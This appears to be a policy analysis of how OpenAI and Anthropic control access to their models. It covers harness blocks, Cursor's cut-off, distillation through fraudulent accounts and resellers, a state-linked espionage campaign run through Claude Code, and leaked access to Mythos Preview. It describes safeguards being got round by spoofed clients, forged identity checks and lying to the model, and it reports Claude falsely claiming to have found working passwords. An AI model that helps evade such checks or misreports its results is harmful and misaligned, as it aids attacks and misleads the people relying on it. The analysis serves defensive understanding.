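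A harness on the application side of the line may still do almost everything the earlier sections described. It can run the loop for hours, give the model a shell and a payment interface, and let it write more tools, all without OpenAI's approval. The rest of the policy still applies, including its ban on cyberattacks and fraud. The *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" in areas such as housing, credit and medicine without human review. The 2026 text replaces "decisions" with "actions", and includes transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's interests. An agent that files insurance claims could fall under this even if a person decided to make the claim. But the human review takes place inside the customer's harness, where OpenAI can't observe it.

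An intermediary that breaks the rule may lose access, but OpenAI has to identify it first. Neither the policy nor EconoTimes' description of the new duties includes a deadline for decisions, a list of approved services or a method for finding services that never apply. OpenAI also confirms in its notice *We're updating our Usage Policies* that express permissions in existing contracts continue, so a company whose contract already lets it pass on access may need no new approval. An outsider judging the enforcement would want to know how many services OpenAI has approved, refused and cut off, but the policy doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing those numbers.

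The rule is most likely to work against a company that sells access under its own name, because the company could lose much of its business if it lost OpenAI's models. The rule may meet the cost standard for such a company. A reseller that already uses false accounts to hide its identity has little reason to apply for approval.

### The Cursor cut-off

The clearest example of OpenAI using its power over an outside harness came shortly before the new rule and involved one customer, Cursor, a programming editor that offers AI models from several companies. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a direct competitor of OpenAI.

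Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end the contract. It wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, and gave two examples involving companies SpaceX now owned: Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also said it had greater responsibility for how its coming model, Astra, was used. It had to act soon because the contract let it cancel only within a limited period after a change of owner.

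Musk's admission is good evidence about xAI, but OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor itself of anything and praised its team. The decision therefore rested on who owned the harness. Reviewers can't foresee a change of ownership at launch, and OpenAI could respond to this one because it had written a change-of-control clause into a custom contract. Ordinary customers can also change owners, and OpenAI may not hear about it.

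OpenAI proposed to switch off Cursor's access on 12 November, 76 days after the announcement, which was the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor would keep the existing models but receive no new ones. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* adds that Cursor could choose an earlier date.

After the cut-off, programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, at standard prices, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. They would have lost some convenience, because several of Cursor's features depend on access that runs through Cursor itself (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*). OpenAI would have gained a direct relationship with each user. But the models' replies would still have appeared in software that SpaceX owned,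 so the arrangement would have eased a worry about SpaceX collecting them only if the software kept no copies.

In the end nobody had to switch. On 12 November OpenAI extended the access, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI set no new end date. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. The editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained the GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had cited in August as a reason for caution. OpenAI said that the agreement included stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams had made the agreement possible. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

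The new protections may have resolved OpenAI's objection, but outsiders can't check because the companies haven't described them. Clubic repeats some commercial explanations that the news site TechCrunch offered as guesses. OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling its shares to the public, and SpaceX may have wanted to keep popular models in a product that had cost it $60 billion.

### Safety rule or commercial weapon?

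Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor and now an executive at SpaceX, responded to the August announcement by saying that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026), which quotes him, estimates that about a million people paid for Cursor. The market research firm IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal made access to models a means of competing and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own programming agent. European law offered Cursor little help because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) explains, the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider but not those it cuts off.

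The wording of OpenAI's policy gives this objection some support. The policy forbids customers from using the outputs of OpenAI's models to train models intended as substitutes for them. OpenAI says this is because such training can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. That reason applies equally to a dangerous model that doesn't compete with OpenAI's products, but the ban covers only substitutes.

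OpenAI can answer that a rule may protect its business and still improve safety. A gateway with no safeguards is a problem whether or not it competes with ChatGPT. Banning someone for trying to build malware achieves little if they can reach the same model through a gateway an hour later, and the operator of an approved gateway has at least promised to act against misuse. OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't always favour exclusion either, because it earns money when outside products use its models. It supplied Astra to Grok Build, which a company that wanted only to hurt a rival would probably not have done.

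Approval is an uncertain safeguard because OpenAI can gain by refusing a safe competitor or by accepting a risky customer who pays well. Unfair refusals would be hardest on a small company, such as a router with five employees. It may have to satisfy a supplier that also competes with it, and a two-month wait could use up much of its money. If it appeals against OpenAI's enforcement of the policy, OpenAI hears the appeal. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an outside body to hear appeals would reduce favouritism, though the outside body would need to see the private contracts to judge a case like Cursor's.

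## Anthropic's block on outside harnesses, 2026

On 9 January 2026, Anthropic's servers began rejecting programs that ran on a customer's Claude subscription while presenting themselves as Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent. The block applied to a whole class of harnesses, whereas OpenAI's dispute with Cursor later that year concerned one company's contract. It was a commercial measure rather than a safety one, but it shows how well a developer can recognise and refuse software it doesn't want.

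### Subscriptions and API keys

Anthropic sells Claude in two main ways. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, $100 or $200 for the larger individual plans, and use Claude in Anthropic's apps within usage limits. API customers connect their own programs to Claude with a key and pay for every token. The subscription can be much cheaper for heavy use. One user quoted by VentureBeat in January thought a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices.

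Subscribers log in through OAuth, a standard procedure in which the user signs in on Anthropic's page and the app receives a credential instead of the password. Anthropic wrote the apps that the subscription is meant for and knows how they normally behave, so it can tie the credential to one client (the program that sends the requests) and treat any other behavior as suspect.

API keys are meant to let customers such as the dental clinic write their own programs, so Anthropic should expect unfamiliar software to use them. It also has no official version of the clinic's assistant to compare with the one the clinic built. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page now states that subscription logins are for Anthropic's own apps and that developers of other products should use API keys. Those developers may not offer a Claude login in their products or send requests through their users' plans.

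### The January block

Anthropic imposed the block without warning. According to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a programmer's blog post with a detailed timeline, it began at about 02:20 UTC and affected several popular harnesses, including OpenCode, Cline, RooCode and OpenClaw. These harnesses had sent requests identifying themselves as Claude Code, and Anthropic had now added checks to verify this. Subscribers saw a message that their credential was valid only for Claude Code.

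PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that within hours one developer had posted a patch that he said "should get us working for a while". By the next day Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, had publicly explained that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards against programs imitating Claude Code, and that the API remained the supported way to connect other software. The change had also led Anthropic's abuse filters to ban some accounts automatically. The company called these bans a mistake and reversed them.

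About a day after the block, OpenCode gave its users access to a different model by releasing a version, made with OpenAI's help, that accepted ChatGPT subscriptions. It also launched a $200 monthly plan that reportedly reached models through a business API instead of consumer logins.

In February, after the block, Anthropic added to the confusion by updating its documentation to say that using subscription credentials in any other product broke its terms. After an outcry, it said that nothing was changing, as Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* recounts. On 19 March OpenCode removed its Claude subscription login, after what the blog's timeline describes as legal demands from Anthropic. The login code had stayed in OpenCode for ten weeks after the block, which suggests that the technical checks alone had not settled the matter.

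### OpenClaw and the credits

In an email that a subscriber posted on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Anthropic announced that its subscriptions would stop covering OpenClaw at noon Pacific time on 4 April, and other outside harnesses soon afterwards. OpenClaw is a free agent program that can work around the clock and add new skills to itself. People could still log in to these programs with their Claude accounts, but they would pay for "extra usage" on top of the subscription.

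Anthropic softened the change with a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts on extra usage, and refunds, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026). Heavy users still faced costs of up to 50 times their previous monthly bill, according to The Next Web (2026). An analyst writing in Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* found that his assistant cost $25 to $50 a day once he paid for its use. That would be $750 to $1,500 over a 30-day month, for work that his Max subscription had previously covered.

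Anthropic apparently still let people use OpenClaw through its official command-line program, Claude Code, according to a 21 April report by AI Productivity (2026), a small news site. In that arrangement, OpenClaw sends instructions to Claude Code instead of replacing it.

On 13 May Anthropic announced what VentureBeat called a major reversal. From 15 June, subscribers would receive a separate monthly credit for automated use, including use in outside harnesses. The blog's timeline gives the amounts as $20 for the Pro plan and $100 or $200 for the two Max plans, to be spent at API prices. Zed (2026), the maker of a programming editor, told its users that automated runs of Claude's official tools would also draw on this credit instead of the main subscription. One developer estimated that this amounted to a 25-fold price increase for automated use.

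The plan never took effect. Anthropic paused the change in a 15 June notice on its page *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, so automated runs and outside apps continued to draw on subscription limits. The pause came about two hours after Anthropic declared the new system live, according to a Chinese news article, 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026).

The pause did not restore flat-rate access for every harness. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) describes logging in to a harness called Pi with a Claude account in July. Pi displayed a warning that Anthropic would charge for each token rather than count the use towards the subscription. This was probably because the June notice covered apps built on Anthropic's software kit for agents, while Pi was a separate harness that sent its own requests.

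Anthropic brought credits back on 7 October in a different form. *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 a month for individual Max subscribers and up to $500 for a team to share. The credits pay for ordinary API use, so a subscriber can spend them in an outside harness that accepts an API key. At the Forrester analyst's rate, $100 would last two to four days. The existing limits for Claude Code did not change.

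Anthropic renamed the $200 plan Ultra at the end of October and said it would remove the plan's five-hour usage limit for verified accounts. Newer accounts would keep the limit until they passed verification, a rule meant to prevent fraud and abuse, according to Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026). The Russian report *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026) says a revised usage policy, in force from 12 November, also bans reselling subscriptions through outside proxies.

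### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reading

In January Shihipar gave mostly technical reasons. He said outside harnesses produced unusual traffic without the telemetry (usage data) that Claude Code sends to Anthropic. This made it harder to diagnose problems, set rate limits and help customers, who often blamed the model when the harness was at fault. In April Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, stressed capacity instead. He wrote that Anthropic had designed its subscriptions for different patterns of use and would put customers of its own products and API first. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) reported that the email to subscribers mentioned an "outsized strain on our systems".

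One user asked why the choice of program mattered, since subscribers had the same usage limits whichever one they used. It matters because a flat price can depend on most people staying well below their limits. Suppose 100 subscribers pay $200 each, or $20,000 in total. Ninety of them cost $100 each to serve, and the other ten run agents all night and cost $1,000 each. The company spends $19,000 and makes a small profit. If ten more subscribers start running agents all night, the cost rises to $28,000, although nobody has exceeded a limit. These figures are invented, and Anthropic's real costs may be well below its API prices, so nobody outside the company can say how much money it was losing, if any.

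Many critics thought Anthropic was protecting Claude Code. David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block a "paranoid attempt to force devs into Claude Code". Peter Steinberger, creator of OpenClaw, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed harness and then locking out open-source software. The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy charging extra* (2026) notes that Anthropic had released its own computer-control features the month before. Steinberger was not neutral, since he had joined OpenAI and Anthropic's lawyers had objected to his program's original name.

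Cherny replied that the problem was "more about engineering constraints". He had also written improvements to OpenClaw that helped it reuse work Anthropic's servers had already done on earlier parts of a prompt. These made a competing harness cheaper to run, which is some evidence that he meant what he said. But Anthropic did not object to heavy automation as such, since it offered a plugin for Claude Code that kept the agent working in a loop until its program passed the tests. Anthropic set the rate limits in its own client and received the telemetry from it.

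Other companies' behaviour doesn't settle the argument either. In February Google restricted subscribers who used its Gemini models through OpenClaw, so Anthropic was probably not the only company that found such use expensive. OpenAI let its subscribers use several outside harnesses, perhaps because it was willing to pay for new customers. The block helped Anthropic with both capacity and competition, and both could have motivated it.

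Neither motive has much to do with safety. A subscriber who had given OpenClaw access to email and a shell could leave that access in place after 4 April by paying more, and Anthropic gave a one-time credit toward the extra cost. Anthropic's own Claude Code can also run shell commands. Shihipar wanted telemetry for debugging, rate limits and support, though it might also help a developer notice misuse.

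### How far client recognition works

OpenAI's approval rule depends on intermediaries applying, whereas client recognition can work on programs whose makers never apply. The server compares a program's stated identity with its behavior. A crude imitation of the official client fails this check, and a better one may pass until the developer changes the checks. The official client runs on users' own computers, where they can study it, so the developer can't expect any check to work forever. But the developer can update its client and servers together at any time, and imitators then have to adapt.

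Popular harnesses are the easiest to detect. Garry's List, a site critical of the block, counted 460 contributors to OpenCode, and anyone at Anthropic could download and examine the program.

Stricter checks also flag more innocent people. Suppose 20,000 of a developer's million subscribers use outside harnesses. A check that detects 95% of them finds 19,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 980,000, that adds 4,900 innocent people, about one in five of everyone flagged. That error rate is tolerable if the developer only rejects a single request, but it is too high to justify banning the account.

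Anthropic's checks did not meet the permanent standard, since users were sharing patches within hours. It is unknown whether they met the time-limited standard for any period, because only Anthropic could count the imitations it caught, and no one could count the ones it missed. The checks came closest to meeting the cost standard for users who wanted to run an outside harness all day at the subscription price, because those users now had to keep repairing the connection and risk losing their accounts.

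Anthropic's block was hardly an obstacle for someone who only wanted to use Claude in OpenClaw. According to the blog's timeline, Anthropic never blocked API keys in outside harnesses. With $500, a hobbyist could have run the Forrester analyst's assistant for 10 to 20 days, or a less demanding one for longer.

Anthropic can also withdraw API access, but it has done so by targeting particular companies. In June 2025 it cut most of the capacity it supplied to Windsurf, a code editor, with less than a week's notice. In August 2025 it revoked OpenAI's access, and in January 2026 xAI staff lost access to Claude in Cursor. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to build competing products with Claude. To enforce this ban, Anthropic has to know who the customer is and what they are building. Recognising the harness is not enough, because Cursor, for example, was a legitimate product with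 many other users.

### What "only our harness" would require

To confine Claude to its own harness, Anthropic would have to stop selling general API access, both directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It would also have to prevent other programs from operating its official client, Claude Code. Claude Code has a mode that lets a script submit an instruction and receive the answer as text, for example to produce a daily report. A larger outside harness can use the same mode. Even without this mode, users could copy the model's answers into other software, though slowly.

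Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) indicates who would lose access. Besides people who use Anthropic's apps, it covers developers and businesses with API accounts, customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, and everyone who uses a product with Claude inside it. The dental clinic's patients belong to the last group. Anthropic could keep the clinic as a customer by letting it connect its appointment tool to the official harness. But the clinic would then again decide what Claude's output does to its calendar, and Anthropic would control only the loop between Claude and the tool.

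Anthropic already applies a mild version of this rule to companies that offer Claude Code inside their own products. They must run the program unmodified, and each end user must log in with their own credentials and pay for their own use. This keeps Anthropic's agent loop unchanged and gives Anthropic a direct customer to hold responsible. The hosting company still chooses the computer, the files and the other programs around the agent, so Anthropic doesn't determine what the agent can reach.

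## Fraudulent accounts and resold access, 2025 and 2026

Requiring users to log in with their own credentials helps Anthropic only if those credentials belong to a customer it has agreed to serve. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but in February 2026 it announced that three Chinese AI laboratories had used Claude through fraudulent accounts and trained their own models on its replies.

### The February disclosure

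According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three campaigns produced over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) through about 24,000 accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use and agentic reasoning, programming, data analysis, computer control, vision |
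| MiniMax | over 13 million | tool use and orchestration, agentic programming |

Anthropic lists tool use among the targets of Moonshot and MiniMax, the two laboratories that account for about 99% of the exchanges. It also writes that all three campaigns targeted tool use, but its list for DeepSeek doesn't include it. MiniMax was still collecting replies when Anthropic found its campaign. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

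Anthropic made the attribution itself, relying on internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The announcement describes this evidence but doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also had a political interest in the matter. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) points out that the company has long supported export restrictions to slow Chinese AI. Anthropic used the announcement to argue for them.

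None of the three companies had replied publicly or answered journalists when TechInformed published its report. Fortune (2026) questioned where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method, which laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. Fortune's question applies more to the training than to the fraudulent accounts, which would break Anthropic's terms whatever the companies did with the model's output.

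OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek of distillation a year earlier, and Google had reported more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, according to The Hacker News. In September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused six Chinese companies, including these three, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of their report. This makes the general accusation more credible, but the agencies' report may not be fully independent because Anthropic had been sharing its findings with the authorities.

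### What a single account reveals

The average account in the February campaigns sent

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges.

For a business, 670 requests is a small number. The dental clinic's assistant needed three requests to move one appointment, so if it moved 30 a day, it would pass 670 requests on the eighth day.

A few very busy accounts can skew an average, and Anthropic didn't say how long the February accounts were active. Later disclosures give both the number of accounts and the period. The Alibaba figures below come from a letter to US lawmakers described in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). The other figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

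| Campaign in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | over 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 | about 26 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, requests relayed from its own customers | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 | about 6 |

One person chatting with Claude can easily send 26 messages in a day. Alibaba's traffic was heavier at its peak, when more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, or about 860 each. A programming agent working around the clock could also reach that rate, which is about one exchange every 100 seconds. A per-account limit low enough to stop these campaigns would therefore stop many paying customers.

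Anthropic looks for links between accounts instead. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. A single request for an expert data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations of it from hundreds of accounts stand out.

Links between accounts can strengthen the evidence of fraud. Suppose one honest account in 100 sends long runs of nearly identical requests. Flagging every account that does so would catch 10,000 of every million honest accounts. Now suppose five accounts share a payment card and all five send such runs. If honest accounts behaved independently, the chance of five all doing this would be 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. But honest accounts that share a card seldom behave independently. Five employees of one firm may all paste in the same template, for example, so an investigator still has to find out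 what connects the accounts.

Resellers can weaken these signals. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. Replacing banned accounts is also routine. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together.

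The February measures did not end the practice. By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. It counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, and over 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

### The resellers' other customers

Uren, drawing on a profile by Zilan Qian, describes a Chinese grey market whose resellers serve professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI laboratories. Prices are as much as 70 to 90% below Anthropic's. Resellers can afford this because they collect free sign-up credits, divide one subscription among several users and sell records of their customers' conversations. Some charge for an advanced model and supply a cheaper one.

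At an 80% discount, a hobbyist with $500 can buy access that would cost $2,500 at official prices, provided the reseller is honest. For this buyer, Anthropic's restrictions fall far short of the cost standard. The buyer does give up privacy, however. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought conversations that intermediaries had recorded, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. OpenAI's approval rule for lawful gateways would do little to stop such resellers, which have every reason not to apply.

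Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own models' work, so those customers used Claude without knowing it. DeepSeek selected customers who were using its models in harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode. In those sessions, Claude wrote the tool calls that ran on the customer's computer, although neither the customer nor Anthropic had agreed to the connection. Some of the forwarded requests contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

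### How skill with tools moves into another model

A conversation with the clinic's assistant can also be used as training data, because it records how Claude called the appointment tool and what it did with the result. To distil this skill, a laboratory collects many such conversations and trains its own model to produce the same call when given the same request and tools. If the conversations are varied enough, the model learns when to call a tool, how to fill in the inputs and what to do after an error, even with tools that never appeared in its training data. Laboratories can also use Claude to write practice tasks, which their model learns from by trial and error.

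The second laboratory owns the student model's weights. When a customer connects that model to a shell or a payment interface, the request doesn't pass through Anthropic's API, so Anthropic sees neither the tools nor the calls. Closing the fraudulent accounts stops the laboratory from using them to collect more training data, but it doesn't remove the capabilities the student model has already gained.

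The students' gains are harder to estimate. Anthropic reports that distillation significantly improved tool use, programming and reasoning in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no scores. In February it made the much larger claim that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, though these laboratories also do their own research. The claim that distilled models lose Claude's safeguards is more plausible. Anthropic runs Claude's monitoring and account bans itself, so copying the model's replies can't copy them, and a laboratory can leave refusals out of the training data.

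Anthropic has also tried to make Claude's replies less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Since Claude Fable 5.1, new API accounts cannot change the instructions, tools or messages that came before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation. This may inconvenience honest customers whose harnesses swap tools partway through a task or condense old messages to save money.

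### An espionage group that supplied its own tools

A hostile customer can do harm without copying the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by GTG-1002, the company's name for what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's roughly 30 targets, in several countries, included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

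The group worked through Claude Code, so a rule confining Claude to Anthropic's own harness would not have stopped it. The group supplied its own tools, mostly open-source programs that security professionals use to test networks, and connected them through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for attaching tools to models. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, so the group had to check its results. The operators had lied to Claude about who they were, and Claude could not verify their story from the conversation.

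Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025 because the activity was so sustained, peaking at several operations per second. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It later expanded its automatic detection of cyberattacks.

The intrusions had already happened by the time of the bans. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to some victims' networks. The group still had its tools after the bans, and Anthropic could not see whether the group later connected them to another company's model.

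### Identity checks

When Anthropic sees signs of resale, or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to prove their identity and ban the account if they fail. Resellers most often exploited the special accounts available to students, security researchers and startups, so Anthropic has also tightened verification for these groups, including honest applicants.

The value of a check depends on how soon Anthropic finds the accounts that get past it. Suppose a reseller pays $20 for each account that passes, an invented figure. At 670 exchanges per account, this adds

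$20 / 670 ≈ $0.03

to the cost of each exchange, or $480,000 for a campaign with 24,000 accounts. If Anthropic closed the accounts ten times sooner, after 67 exchanges, the same campaign would need 240,000 accounts and cost $4.8 million. A large AI company might pay either amount, but a small reseller could find the higher one ruinous.

Uren reports that resellers get past identity checks by forging documents and, when that fails, by recruiting people in low-income countries to complete the verification in person. These checks also fail to catch thieves who use a real customer's account. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

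The checks can also flag eligible users. In November 2026, some users reported losing their accounts after verifying with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). These are the users' own reports, and some of the users may have been in China. But a passport shows nationality, and Anthropic's rule for individuals concerns where they are, so a Chinese student in Paris could be eligible and still look suspicious.

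### Regional bans

Anthropic's original regional ban did not stop a company based in China from using Claude through a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) formally extended the ban in September 2025 to organisations controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operated. This included any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. The Decoder linked the change to a Financial Times report on the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore.

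A new version of the rule, which Anthropic described as a clarification of its existing policy, took effect on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that it covers use from an unsupported region, organisations incorporated or headquartered there, and organisations that people or companies there control or majority-own. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*, adds that the rule also applies to access through cloud platforms and resellers, whatever the citizenship or location of a company's staff. A firm in Berlin with only German employees would therefore lose access to Claude if its majority owner was in Moscow.

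This rule gives Anthropic clear grounds to refuse a known subsidiary, but it has little effect on a shell company until somebody discovers who owns it. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Berlin. Anthropic would have to trace ownership past the Berlin firm's immediate owner to find the connection, and a false declaration might hide it completely.

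The ban also creates demand for the resellers. Students and programmers who can't buy Claude from Anthropic pay someone else for it, and their requests help hide the laboratories' requests. Selling to them directly would shrink the grey market and give Anthropic a better idea of who they are, but the laboratories would still have a reason to hide because Anthropic forbids distillation. Anthropic defends the ban mainly by arguing that authoritarian states can compel companies under their control to share data and cooperate with intelligence agencies. How much the ban achieves against such states depends on how many of the excluded companies turn to resellers.

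### Sharing indicators between companies

Anthropic shares technical signs of these campaigns with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. This helps because resellers spread their accounts over several companies' services, and several laboratories may use the same reseller. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so identifying one user of the network could help a company find the others.

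Without cooperation between companies, better protection at one can push the traffic elsewhere. The Chinese laboratory Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable. According to Anthropic, it gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff judged those models' safeguards weaker.

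Sharing warnings can also spread mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly connects a small firm's internet address with a reseller, and three other companies act on the warning, the firm may lose four suppliers at once without knowing where the accusation began. Companies can limit this by treating an outside warning as a reason to investigate rather than proof, and by telling customers how to appeal. Investigating first takes longer, and a reseller can use the time to open new accounts.

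All the campaigns that Anthropic reported in September targeted models on general sale. It had observed no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

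## Claude Mythos Preview: release to selected organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release for general sale because of the model's skill at breaking into software. About 50 organisations received access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Because Anthropic chose each customer itself, it faced less risk of the fraudulent sign-ups that had occurred with its public models. But it had to trust everyone inside those organisations, and its own suppliers, not to let anyone else use the model.

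### Why Anthropic held the model back

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the core of Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

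Anthropic was describing its own product, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the promotion "fear-based marketing". But some outside evidence supports the claims. The maintainers of all three programs had patched the flaws by the time of the announcement. Mozilla also used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*.

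The same skill can be used to repair flaws or exploit them. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted defenders to find and fix as many flaws as possible first. It also had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to develop them on a less capable model. Of the standards in the first section, Anthropic was aiming for the time-limited one. It never claimed that it could keep such abilities from attackers forever, and in June it estimated that many other companies would have them within 6 to 12 months.

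Eleven companies and foundations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, which they could use to scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic expected the partners' work to include testing compiled programs without seeing their source code, and penetration testing (simulating an attack to find out how far it gets). It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

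Participants could reach the model through Anthropic's API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they could run it in their own harnesses. Anthropic limited who used Mythos Preview and for what purpose, but largely left the choice of tools to participants, who could not run penetration tests without attack tools.

### Unauthorised use from the first day

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of outsiders had been using the model since the day it was announced. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord where people look for information about unreleased models. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person who asked not to be named.

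One member of the channel worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group combined this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, to work out where the model was. The group gave screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg.

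According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the users said they had built simple websites with the model and had not used it for cyberattacks. They reportedly avoided cyberattacks so that they would not be detected. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity extended beyond that vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. It didn't confirm when the access began, how many people had it or what they did. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model that day, but the public has only the group's word for what its members had refrained from doing in the previous two weeks.

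It is also unclear when the group's access ended. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access on 21 April, so the access lasted at least two weeks. Later that month VKTR, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the users got in, whether it had shut them out, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation since then.

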